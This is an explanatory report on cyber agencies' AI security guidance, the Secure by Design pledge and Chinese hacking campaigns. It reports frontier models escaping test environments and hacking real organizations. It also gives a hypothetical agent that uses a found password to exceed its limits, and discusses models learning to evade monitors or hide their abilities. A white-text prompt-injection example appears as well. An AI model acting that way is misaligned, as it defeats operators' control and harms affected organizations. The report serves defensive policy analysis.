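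The government then announced plans but imposed no duties. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might apply only to victims and not to AI companies.

ANSSI works more closely with its country's AI institute. In January 2025, the French government launched INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, as a partnership of existing bodies that includes ANSSI. The secretary-general to whom ANSSI reports helps steer INESIA. In its 2024 recommendations on generative AI, ANSSI advises organizations not to let these systems carry out critical actions on their networks automatically. Following this advice would limit the damage from a hijacked or misaligned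 model.

BSI and ANSSI published joint advice on AI coding assistants in 2024. In February 2026 BSI warned that attackers can deliberately subvert language models, according to Embedded Software Engineering's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*. In August it warned about AI agents whose fidelity to their goals becomes a security risk, a subject listed under that month in Security-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*. Such agents can do harm without an attacker, so BSI's work now extends somewhat beyond AI security in the narrow sense. Germany had no AI safety institute in the international network of such institutes formed in November 2024, and BSI's own AI specialists have done part of the work of such an institute.

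### Who led the 2023 joint guidelines

Advocates of working with CISA often cite the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed in November 2023, as a sign of what civilian cyber agencies can achieve. The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, says "GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre" led their development with help from CISA. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described the two agencies as joint leaders.

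Australia, Canada and New Zealand also signed through cyber centers that belong to their signals intelligence agencies. South Korea signed through its National Intelligence Service, and the NSA and FBI signed alongside CISA. ANSSI and BSI were among the signatories outside the intelligence services.

The NCSC, which led the guidelines, has a defensive job, but it is not a "civilian, defense-only" agency like CISA. Its chief executive reports to the head of GCHQ, which breaks into foreign computers, though GCHQ, unlike the NSA, is not part of a defense ministry.

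## Secure by Design: asking software makers to take responsibility

Unlike Germany's BSI, CISA can't fine software companies for neglecting security, so in April 2023 it began a campaign called Secure by Design to persuade them to take more responsibility for their customers' security. Hundreds of companies eventually signed a voluntary pledge, which makes the campaign a useful test case for whether voluntary commitments will change how AI developers behave.

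### Who pays for insecure software

The water company's chlorine controller still had the password printed in its manual because the maker had given every unit the same one. Suppose redesigning the controller so that each unit had its own password would cost the maker $500,000 and save 2,000 utilities an average of $1,000 a year each in emergency repairs and staff time, or $2 million a year in total. The maker would see none of that money unless buyers paid more for the safer controller, and most buyers can't tell which controller is safer. Software contracts also usually limit what a customer can recover from the maker after an attack. The maker therefore has good financial reasons to keep the shared password.

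CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the campaign's founding paper, applies this argument to the whole industry. Makers have tended to fix flaws after selling a product, leaving customers to install the patches "at their own expense". Some makers also ship products with unsafe settings and publish a "hardening guide", a list of changes for customers to make themselves. A small hospital may have nobody who understands the list. CISA argues that it is more efficient for a few makers to fix a problem once than for millions of customers to work around it.

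CISA concedes that better security may raise development costs, but says it lowers maintenance and patching costs in the long run. If security reliably saved software makers money, they would need little persuading to invest in it. The case for intervention is stronger if security costs them money overall, because then the market will not supply enough of it.

### Three principles

CISA published the paper with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of six allied countries, according to Security Magazine's *Secure-by-design and -default principles released by CISA* (2023). The paper set out three principles for software makers to follow.

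1. Take ownership of customers' security outcomes. A maker should judge itself by whether customers are safer, and not by how much it spent on security. Products should come with safe settings already on and should not charge extra for basic protections. CISA staff wrote that a customer's safety should not depend on being able to afford additional products.
2. Embrace "radical transparency and accountability". Makers should publish complete records of their flaws and share what they learn from customers, such as how many use stronger logins.
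3. Lead from the top. Senior executives decide what a company spends money on, so they have to make security a priority and reward the teams that deliver it.

The October 2023 revision kept the principles and explained how companies could provide evidence of following them. CISA reported that eight more countries and international organizations endorsed it. The revision also encouraged customers to ask sellers hard questions, and it extended the principles to makers of AI systems because AI is software too. A footnote defines "safety" as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity, so the definition excludes harm that an AI system causes without an attacker.

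The NSA endorsed both versions, although fewer flaws in commercial software would leave its own hackers fewer ways into foreign networks.

### Seven goals

In May 2024 CISA turned the principles into a pledge that companies could sign. Under the *Secure by Design Pledge*, a company promises a "good-faith effort" over one year toward seven goals, and it should publish any measurable progress.

| Goal | Examples of what counts as progress |
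|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login | Turning it on by default, or publishing the share of users who have it |
| Fewer default passwords shared across a product | Publishing how many products still have them, or how many customers have stopped using them |
| Fewer flaws of one or more entire types | Publishing an analysis of the decline, or a plan for moving to programming languages that prevent the flaw |
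| More customers installing patches | Adding automatic updates, or publishing the share of users on each version |
| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Publishing a policy that permits public testing, promises not to sue good-faith researchers, provides a way to report flaws and allows researchers to publish them |
| Better CVE records | Listing serious flaws promptly, with the type of mistake and the affected product in every record |
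| More evidence for customers investigating intrusions | Including activity logs in the basic product, or publishing a plan to add them |

The third goal is the most ambitious. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a box on a website, such as the customer name field, and the site's software runs it. The software maker can fix that box and wait for someone to find the next one, or it can change how all its software queries databases so that typed text is always treated as data. The second approach takes longer but removes the whole type of flaw. CISA warned that a company doing this might list more flaws at first, because it would be looking for them, and that customers should not hold this against it.

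Companies can largely choose how to meet the goals. They can start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. A company that makes no measurable progress on a goal is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried. The pledge covers business software and cloud services but not physical products, so the maker of the chlorine controller could sign it without changing the controller's password.

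### What signers did

The Secure by Design pledge had 68 signers at its launch and 248 about six months later, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an interview with Cable, who helped run the campaign. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* reported that about 300 firms had signed by April 2025.

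Far fewer companies published evidence of progress than signed the pledge. Halfway through the first year, Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" reports that showed concrete, measurable progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies in June 2025, after the first signers' year had ended. But it left out Google, whose work Cable had praised, and the security company Sophos, which had already published an update, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*.

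These gaps matter because CISA was relying on the list to hold companies to account. Cable said CISA would probably not remove companies that failed to follow through, since a signer with no report on the page would stand out. But if companies that did report are also missing from the page, a customer can't tell whether a missing company failed to report.

Cable credited the pledge with speeding up improvements, such as Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication and Fortinet's requirement that customers receive automatic security updates. He also described monthly meetings at which engineers from different companies compared their methods in front of about 150 people. A pledge could plausibly help through such meetings, because engineers can copy solutions they hear about from competitors. But Cable had an interest in the campaign's success, and most of these companies had other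 reasons to act.

Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other businesses, is a good example. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of Snowflake customers that had not turned on multi-factor authentication, including AT&T. Snowflake later announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, and CISA included the announcement in its list of progress reports. This is a strong measure because it would protect customers who never read a hardening guide. But CISA did not check whether companies carried out such plans, and after such a public series of thefts, Snowflake would probably have made the change without the pledge.

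Statistics on adoption raise similar problems. A company with 100,000 users, 2,000 of them administrators, might report that the share with multi-factor authentication rose from 60 to 80 percent during its pledge year. The 20,000 users who still lack it could include every administrator, and an intruder can do far more damage with an administrator's account than with an ordinary one. CISA therefore suggested publishing separate figures for administrators. It also suggested separate figures for each authentication method, because codes sent by text message are easier to steal than newer credentials such as passkeys. Even a full breakdown would not show how much of the increase the pledge caused. If adoption had already been growing by 15 points a year, the pledge could account for about five of the 20 points. Outsiders would need figures from before the pledge and from similar companies that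 did not sign it.

CVE records come closest to allowing such a comparison, because they are public and cover both signers and non-signers. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers of MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program for CISA, said that a growing majority of records now include the type of mistake behind the flaw, supplied by the organization that issued the record, and that the categories were becoming more precise. The sixth goal asked for this, but Summers attributed it to a wider appreciation of root causes and did not separate signers from other companies.

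### What an unverified pledge leaves unknown

CISA states that it neither enforces nor verifies the pledge. Outsiders can check some of the goals, such as whether a company has a disclosure policy on its website, but checking others requires information that only the company has, such as how many of its products still have default passwords. The companies that publish figures are likely to be those with good figures, so readers can learn little about the other signers from their reports.

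Cable saw the problem and said CISA planned to have a civil society organization review companies' progress, because the agency didn't want to be both organizer and judge. A reviewer would have helped, but would still have had to rely on what companies chose to publish. The Federal Trade Commission would find it hard to build a deception case on the pledge itself, because companies promised only to make an effort.

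### Federal purchasing rules

The government had more leverage as a customer. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds intrusion, President Biden signed an executive order that led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish a set of secure development practices. In 2022 and 2023, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain statements, called attestations, that their software suppliers followed those practices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA wrote a standard attestation form and set up a repository for the statements in March 2024.

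Attestations were still self-reported, but a company that refused to provide one risked losing federal customers, and an executive who knowingly signed a false one risked prosecution. The pledge carried neither risk. Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, Biden ordered officials to write attestations into federal purchasing rules and told CISA to validate a sample of them, which would have added some of the checking that the pledge lacked.

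President Trump withdrew those instructions in June 2025. On January 23, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget also cancelled the general requirement. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements* quotes the office's director, Russell Vought, calling the old rules "unproven and burdensome". He also said they had neglected the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but they now decide what to require.

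"Unproven" is fair, because agencies had used the standard form for less than two years, but "burdensome" is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who runs SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. The new policy may even create more work for suppliers, because its case-by-case approach is likely to increase uncertainty, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

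An agency with skilled buyers could now demand more than the old form required. A small agency has less bargaining power with a large software company and can no longer rely on a government-wide rule.

### Industry pressure and the departures of 2025

Companies had weakened the pledge before they signed it. CISA's original version contained firmer commitments, but executives objected that the agency was in effect trying to regulate software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA needed the companies to sign and could not force them to, so it had little choice but to compromise.

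The objections continued after Trump's election. In March 2025 BSA, a large software trade association, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity". BSA did not mention Secure by Design, and the White House did not say publicly what it planned for the initiative, so it is hard to know how much the lobbying mattered.

The campaign lost its leaders in 2025. Cable left CISA in January. Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, and Lauren Zabierek, a former Air Force intelligence officer, announced their resignations on April 21, as staff were leaving throughout the agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted the administration's deferred-resignation offer. Bridget Bean, the acting director, said CISA's approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to the principles.

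CISA still argues that software makers should take responsibility for security. In August 2026 it published a review of the flaws that attackers had exploited in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Many belonged to old, well-understood types such as SQL injection, some of which experts had called "unforgivable" as early as 2007, according to SC Media's *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices*. CISA blamed companies' culture and working habits more than technical difficulty. The review shows that much of the problem remained, but it doesn't prove that the pledge failed, because attackers often exploit software written years earlier.

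### The Software Safety Institute and the flaw catalogs

Lord and Zabierek first moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, and on November 9, 2026, they launched their own nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, they argue that the software industry's incentives still reward speed over customers' safety, and that AI is now exposing flaws that companies left in place for years. They believe customers can't patch fast enough to keep up, so software makers have to stop creating the flaws.

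The institute plans to measure the state of software security, change the incentives that shape it and raise public expectations of software makers. The first could provide the outside measurement that the pledge lacked, though Lord and Zabierek led the campaign and would be poor judges of it. The institute depends on donations and is now asking for them.

One of its first proposals concerns the National Vulnerability Database, in which NIST adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to entries in the CVE catalog. NIST used to do this for every flaw but stopped on April 15, 2026, because submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Surging CVE disclosures force NIST to shake up workflows* (2026). It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses and flaws in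 critical software. In August it asked the public how to modernize the database.

Lord and Zabierek replied jointly with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They argue that the main problem is that nobody is accountable for a record when it is created, and that more processing capacity at NIST would not solve this. They recommend four structural changes that would make software makers responsible for the quality of the records.

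Having software makers complete the vulnerability records for their own products applies the first Secure by Design principle. A maker knows its own code, so it can usually identify the cause of a flaw more precisely than a NIST analyst can. But it also has a motive to understate the flaw's severity. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that issued the record has supplied one, so if makers take on more of this work, someone else will need to check it.

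### What AI developers might promise

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, and all three develop AI models. Their experience with it suggests which AI safety promises would be easiest to get and which easiest to verify.

The seven goals concern how companies build and support their products, and none requires a company to delay a release. CISA's paper urged software makers to put security ahead of new features and speed to market, but the pledge did not make this a goal. AI safety advocates often want a developer to promise to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. In a race with competitors, keeping that promise could be a far greater sacrifice for the developer than turning on multi-factor authentication was for any signer of CISA's pledge. Companies that persuaded CISA to soften the pledge would probably fight even harder against a promise to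 delay releases.

AI developers' promises would also be harder to verify. If a developer promised to publish its test results before each release, anyone could check whether it had. If it promised to reduce how often its models deceive the people testing them, it would choose the tests, the models and the starting point for comparison, much like a software maker that promised to reduce one type of flaw. Attackers and independent researchers eventually find many of the flaws a software maker misses, which gives outsiders some check on its claims. They might find nothing if a model successfully hid its abilities.

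A voluntary pledge can still establish what good practice looks like, give engineers a reason to ask for money, and provide wording that a later law can adopt. But it can also disappear quickly. Secure by Design lost the three officials most closely associated with it within four months, and a four-paragraph memorandum cancelled the attestation requirement that supported it.

CISA has compared its campaign to the one for safer cars in the 1960s, when Ralph Nader linked car design to road deaths. Carmakers had offered seat belts as an option in the 1950s, and most drivers went without them. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set car safety standards, and from 1968 new cars had to have seat belts.

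## The 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development and their successors

The Secure by Design principles reached AI developers mainly through the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development (the 2023 joint guidelines), published on November 27, 2023. The NCSC led the work with help from CISA. Governments have since issued several more documents on AI security, and CISA has led few of them.

### Bletchley Park and the 23 seals

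Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The NCSC described the guidelines as building on that summit. Much of the drafting must have started earlier, because 23 agencies and 16 outside organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could hardly have agreed on a technical text in under four weeks. The NCSC had published principles for securing machine learning in 2022, and in June 2023 its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, warned against adding security to AI systems as an afterthought.

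CISA published its own Roadmap for AI in the same month. The law firm summary *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, from Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the roadmap's five lines of work: using AI responsibly at CISA, promoting secure AI software, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with other agencies, and building AI expertise among its staff. Much of this work carried out an executive order that President Biden had signed on October 30 and that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

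An agency "co-seals" a document to endorse its advice, adding its emblem beside those of the agencies that led the writing. The seal does not show how much of the text, if any, the agency wrote, and it creates no obligations for the agency or for companies in its country.

Accounts of the guidelines give different numbers of agencies and countries. The NCSC counted 21 agencies and ministries besides itself and CISA, which matches CISA's total of 23. Both figures are right if Estonia's two bodies count separately. The NCSC's list of signatories by country comes to 22 because it omits Poland's digital ministry. There are 18 countries, including Britain and the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's headline implies 19, probably because the NCSC had referred to "17 other countries", which meant countries other than Britain.

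Fifteen countries that signed the Bletchley declaration did not endorse the guidelines, among them China, India and Brazil. China's absence is unsurprising, since the agencies involved spend much of their time on Chinese hackers. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced around the time of the summit to test advanced models were not among the endorsers either, so they had no formal part in the first international advice on securing those models.

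### Securing a claims model in four stages

The guidelines apply to every kind of machine learning, but the agencies wrote them primarily for companies that build on models hosted by someone else or accessed through an application programming interface (API). The laboratories that train the most capable models were a secondary audience.

ClaimSort, an imaginary firm, is close to the guidelines' intended reader. It downloads a free language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 200,000 old insurance claims, and sells insurers access through an API. When an insurer sends a new claim, the model recommends paying it, refusing it or passing it to a person. The full text of the guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, divides the work of a firm like ClaimSort into four stages.

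At the design stage, the firm should train its staff to recognize threats, ask whether AI is the right tool, and work out what would happen if an attacker takes over the model or it "behaves unexpectedly". It should also restrict the actions the model can trigger, with safeguards outside the model if necessary. ClaimSort could have ordinary software hold every payment above $1,000 until a person approves it, so that a claimant who fooled the model could steal only small sums at a time.

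The development section covers suppliers, records and technical debt, which means shortcuts that save engineers time but have to be fixed later. ClaimSort should track each version of its model and data so that it can return to a "known good state". If it discovered that an employee had slipped 500 invented claims into the training data, all marked as paid, it could restore the version from before they were added.

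Before deployment, the firm should secure its servers, plan for incidents, test the model and make the safest settings the default. It should also put controls on the channel customers use to send queries. A competitor that cannot steal the model might send it 300,000 made-up claims and train a copy on the answers. ClaimSort can look for this by checking whether a customer sends more claims in a week than it could plausibly receive in a year.

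Once the system is in use, the firm should monitor its inputs and outputs, install updates and share what it learns. A major update should count as a new version, because retraining can change a model's behavior in unplanned ways. ClaimSort could let insurers test the retrained model on last year's claims before relying on it for new ones.

### Weights, hostile inputs and incidents

Much of the guidelines' advice is ordinary security practice applied to new software. The advice on model weights and on inputs designed to mislead a model is more specific to AI.

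A provider should protect its weights from theft and from reconstruction through queries, and should compute a cryptographic hash of the weights file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so ClaimSort can check each morning that the model it is running is the one it trained. The agencies advise handling weights that come from someone else as untrusted code, because some file formats can hide a program that runs when an engineer opens the file.

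The guidelines do not specify how strongly model weights should be protected, so a small firm worried about a competitor gets the same advice as a laboratory worried about a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 RAND, which contributed to the guidelines, proposed five security levels for weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

The agencies use the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit fundamental weaknesses in how these systems work. In one kind, prompt injection, a claimant might use white text in his PDF to tell the model that a manager has already approved the claim. A person would not see the text, but the model would read it. The guidelines recommend checking inputs, logging them and looking for unusual ones. The NCSC has since warned that prompt injection may never be entirely preventable, so ClaimSort's $1,000 limit matters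 more than its filter.

The agencies tell providers to assume that incidents will happen, keep offline backups, train responders, and give customers audit logs at no extra charge. They encourage providers to join information-sharing groups and to let researchers report flaws. They do not set a deadline for reporting an incident or name a government body to report it to.

The agencies advise providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but they set no pass mark. They put tests of safety and fairness out of scope and give little attention to misalignment. Their reading list includes the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, so they knew of wider concerns and left them to others.

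### Legal force and evidence of use

The guidelines are voluntary, and the agencies disclaim liability for any harm from following them. The guidelines could still matter in court. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that many American laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without defining it for AI, and that regulators might use the guidelines as a baseline. If criminals stole claimants' medical details from ClaimSort, a regulator could ask why the firm had ignored advice from 23 agencies. No well-known case has tested that argument.

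Nobody seems to have measured how many companies follow the guidelines, and unlike CISA's Secure by Design pledge, they have no list of signers. The best evidence of their influence is the standards that grew out of them. In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI that drew on the guidelines. Its 13 principles follow the guidelines' four stages and add a fifth for the end of a system's life, when ClaimSort would have to dispose safely of old weights and claimants' data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that spring and later into a European Standard. An insurer can write a standard into a contract and have an auditor check ClaimSort against it, which would be hard with advice that relies on words like "appropriate".

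Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that the guidelines had less influence on the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Three of the four companies named here had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, which recommended restricting the actions that AI components can trigger. Cybersecurity experts said the companies' test environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. However, the guidelines mainly concern systems offered to customers, and in 2023 few people expected a model under test to break into another company's network.

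### Which agencies led the later guidance

Press releases are a poor guide to who led a joint document because each agency tends to put itself first. When it announced the 2023 guidelines, NSA (2023) listed itself ahead of the NCSC and CISA and emphasized the guidelines' use in military and other national security systems. The order of authors on the documents and words such as "joins" and "co-sealing" are better evidence.

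| Published | Document | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC, with CISA |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA |
| January 2025 | UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Britain's science and technology department |
| May 2025 | AI Data Security | NSA |
| December 2025 | Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology | CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate |
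| May 2026 | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | Probably the Australian Signals Directorate and the NSA |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement | Six agency heads jointly |
| October 2026 | Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation | NIST, with the NSA and CISA |

A branch of GCHQ had the lead at the start, so it could not simply pass from civilian to military hands. In the United States, though, the NSA took over advice on protecting models and data within five months of the 2023 guidelines. The NSA had set up an AI Security Center in September 2023, and the center's April 2024 guidance was mainly for defense contractors and the owners of national security systems. It went further than the 2023 guidelines on weights, recommending that organizations keep them in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network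 or in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering. The May 2025 guidance covered the data used to train and run AI systems. One danger it described involves training sets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace the page behind it, so that developers who download the data later get whatever the attacker put there.

CISA kept the lead on operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as water treatment. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, published principles for using AI in these systems, and NSA described itself as joining the two agencies. The principles advise operators not to let language models make safety decisions.

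The guidance of May 1, 2026 was the first from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, to deal specifically with AI agents, which take actions on their own. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages. Under the guidance, organizations should start with low-risk tasks and keep people in charge of the rest. An insurer that wanted ClaimSort's model to pay claims without approval might begin with claims for lost luggage. The risks include agents "acting in unexpected ways", and TechTarget's *News brief* lists "behavioral misalignment" among the concerns. By 2026, the cyber agencies were paying some attention to harm that starts with the system itself.

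Several reports named CISA first when describing this guidance, but the NSA lists CISA among the agencies "co-sealing" it, along with those of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA and the Australians therefore probably wrote it.

Other publications followed, some without CISA. In September 2026 the NSA issued advice on basic defenses against AI-assisted attacks (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*). Four days after Jamison's report, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, as ClaimSort's competitor did with its made-up claims. The 2023 guidelines had warned of this kind of copying without naming a country.

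### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On June 22, 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies published a joint statement warning that frontier AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists signatories from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, the NSA and CISA. All of them worked within signals intelligence agencies except CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen.

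The statement advises business leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. The agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new, but there is now less time to act on it because AI is shortening the interval between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

The agencies also tell companies to adopt AI for defense because "adversaries are already using AI to move faster", and warn that delay will put them at a disadvantage. This adds some race pressure, but mostly on companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. An electricity company that follows the advice will buy more AI tools and patch its systems sooner, and the patching should make everyone safer. The agencies do not discuss whether developers should ever hold a model back, and a developer could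 cite the statement to justify releasing one quickly to defenders.

### "Super intelligence" and control incidents

The newest guidance responds to the escapes of summer 2026 and uses unfamiliar terms. An executive order of September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same statutory definition as the old one, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. When officials write about "SI agents", they mean the AI agents that companies already have, although safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

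On October 16, NIST (part of the Commerce Department), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Its most important addition is the definition of an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by its operator. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident is caused by the AI system, and the harm need not involve hacking.

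In the ClaimSort example, if the firm tells an agent to clear a backlog, and the agent finds a manager's password and approves the claims itself, that is a control incident even if every claim was genuine. If the agent does this because a claimant planted hidden text, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the case belongs with ordinary attacks.

The practices assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use machines, limit communication between them, and prevent them from tampering with the software that monitors them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes later steps, such as replaying an incident after a repair to see whether the new controls would have caught it. After an incident during training, developers should avoid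 recovery methods that make later misbehavior harder to detect. For instance, penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it might teach the model to avoid the monitor.

The agencies also advise against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that monitoring almost entirely by AI had become standard industry practice because tests produce too much data for people to read, Johnson reported. The agencies also want developers to work with independent outside auditors, but developers are not required to.

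Johnson's report listed CISA first among the authors, but the document itself first lists NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the renamed body that tests AI models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also reported that the center had developed the practices with CISA and NSA. NSA (2026) again described its role as joining the others. A civilian agency other than CISA therefore led the guidance closest to safety advocates' concerns.

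This difference affects who receives incident reports. According to National Law Review, developers should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's center and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Because CISA is not a named recipient of the voluntary reports and the CIRCIA reporting rule has not taken effect, CISA could learn less about an escaped agent than the NSA does.

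The voluntary reports are supposed to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. That information could be as useful to the NSA's hackers as an unpatched flaw, so a developer worried about this could send its reports only to NIST.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin, announced plans to update the agency's main handbook for responding to cyber incidents, along with the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that the new edition may have two parts. The first would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. The second, which NIST has not yet committed to writing, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that could cause harm.

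## Chinese intrusions and the case made for cyber defense

CISA officials increasingly cite China as the reason companies should secure their systems. Their evidence comes mainly from two hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft coined both names and uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to the Chinese state. The campaigns had different purposes, and people have drawn opposite lessons from them about how fast American companies should develop AI.

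### Volt Typhoon and preparation for sabotage

Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries first disclosed Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA wrote with the NSA and the FBI, gave a fuller official account in February 2024. The three agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some of the organizations were in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies did not say how many victims there were in total.

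The hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router or firewall that faced the internet. They then looked for an administrator's password and used it to reach the server that checks every employee's login. They copied that server's file of all accounts and scrambled passwords, and probably unscrambled the passwords on their own computers. They could then log in as real employees, and in some cases they may have kept to office hours to avoid suspicion. They rarely installed malicious software and mostly used tools already on the machines, a method called "living off the land" that leaves ordinary antivirus programs with little to detect.

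The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this largely from how little the hackers did once inside. Spies normally copy documents, but these intruders returned to the same organizations for years to refresh their stolen passwords and otherwise stayed quiet. In one case, they probably copied the account file from three servers over four years. They also tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would give access to industrial equipment. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved to another. Some victims were small organizations with weak security, which would have had few secrets worth stealing.

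Nobody has publicly shown that the group switched anything off, so the judgment concerns its intentions. That judgment comes partly from the NSA, which has experience breaking into foreign networks and an interest in Congress taking the threat seriously. In one well-documented case, the security company Dragos reported in 2025 that the hackers had spent more than 300 days inside the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, and had taken data on the layout of its grid. That data would be useful to a saboteur but might also interest a spy. But espionage alone would not easily explain why the hackers tried passwords on industrial controllers.

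China denies responsibility. Its foreign ministry called the accusation disinformation. In 2024, a Chinese government center that studies computer viruses blamed a criminal ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing the campaign to win funding. The ransomware explanation is weak, because such gangs lock files and demand payment, and these intruders made no demands. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The American officials who described the meeting said the remarks were somewhat ambiguous.

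The publicity did not end Volt Typhoon's campaign. The FBI broke up one of the group's relay networks in December 2023, but the hackers had already begun building another. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described the replacement, which it calls Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that a session would start on a rented server abroad, pass through hacked home routers and other devices, and leave through a hacked device in the United States, so the victim would see what looked like domestic traffic. According to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), lead researcher Michael Horka said the group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes.

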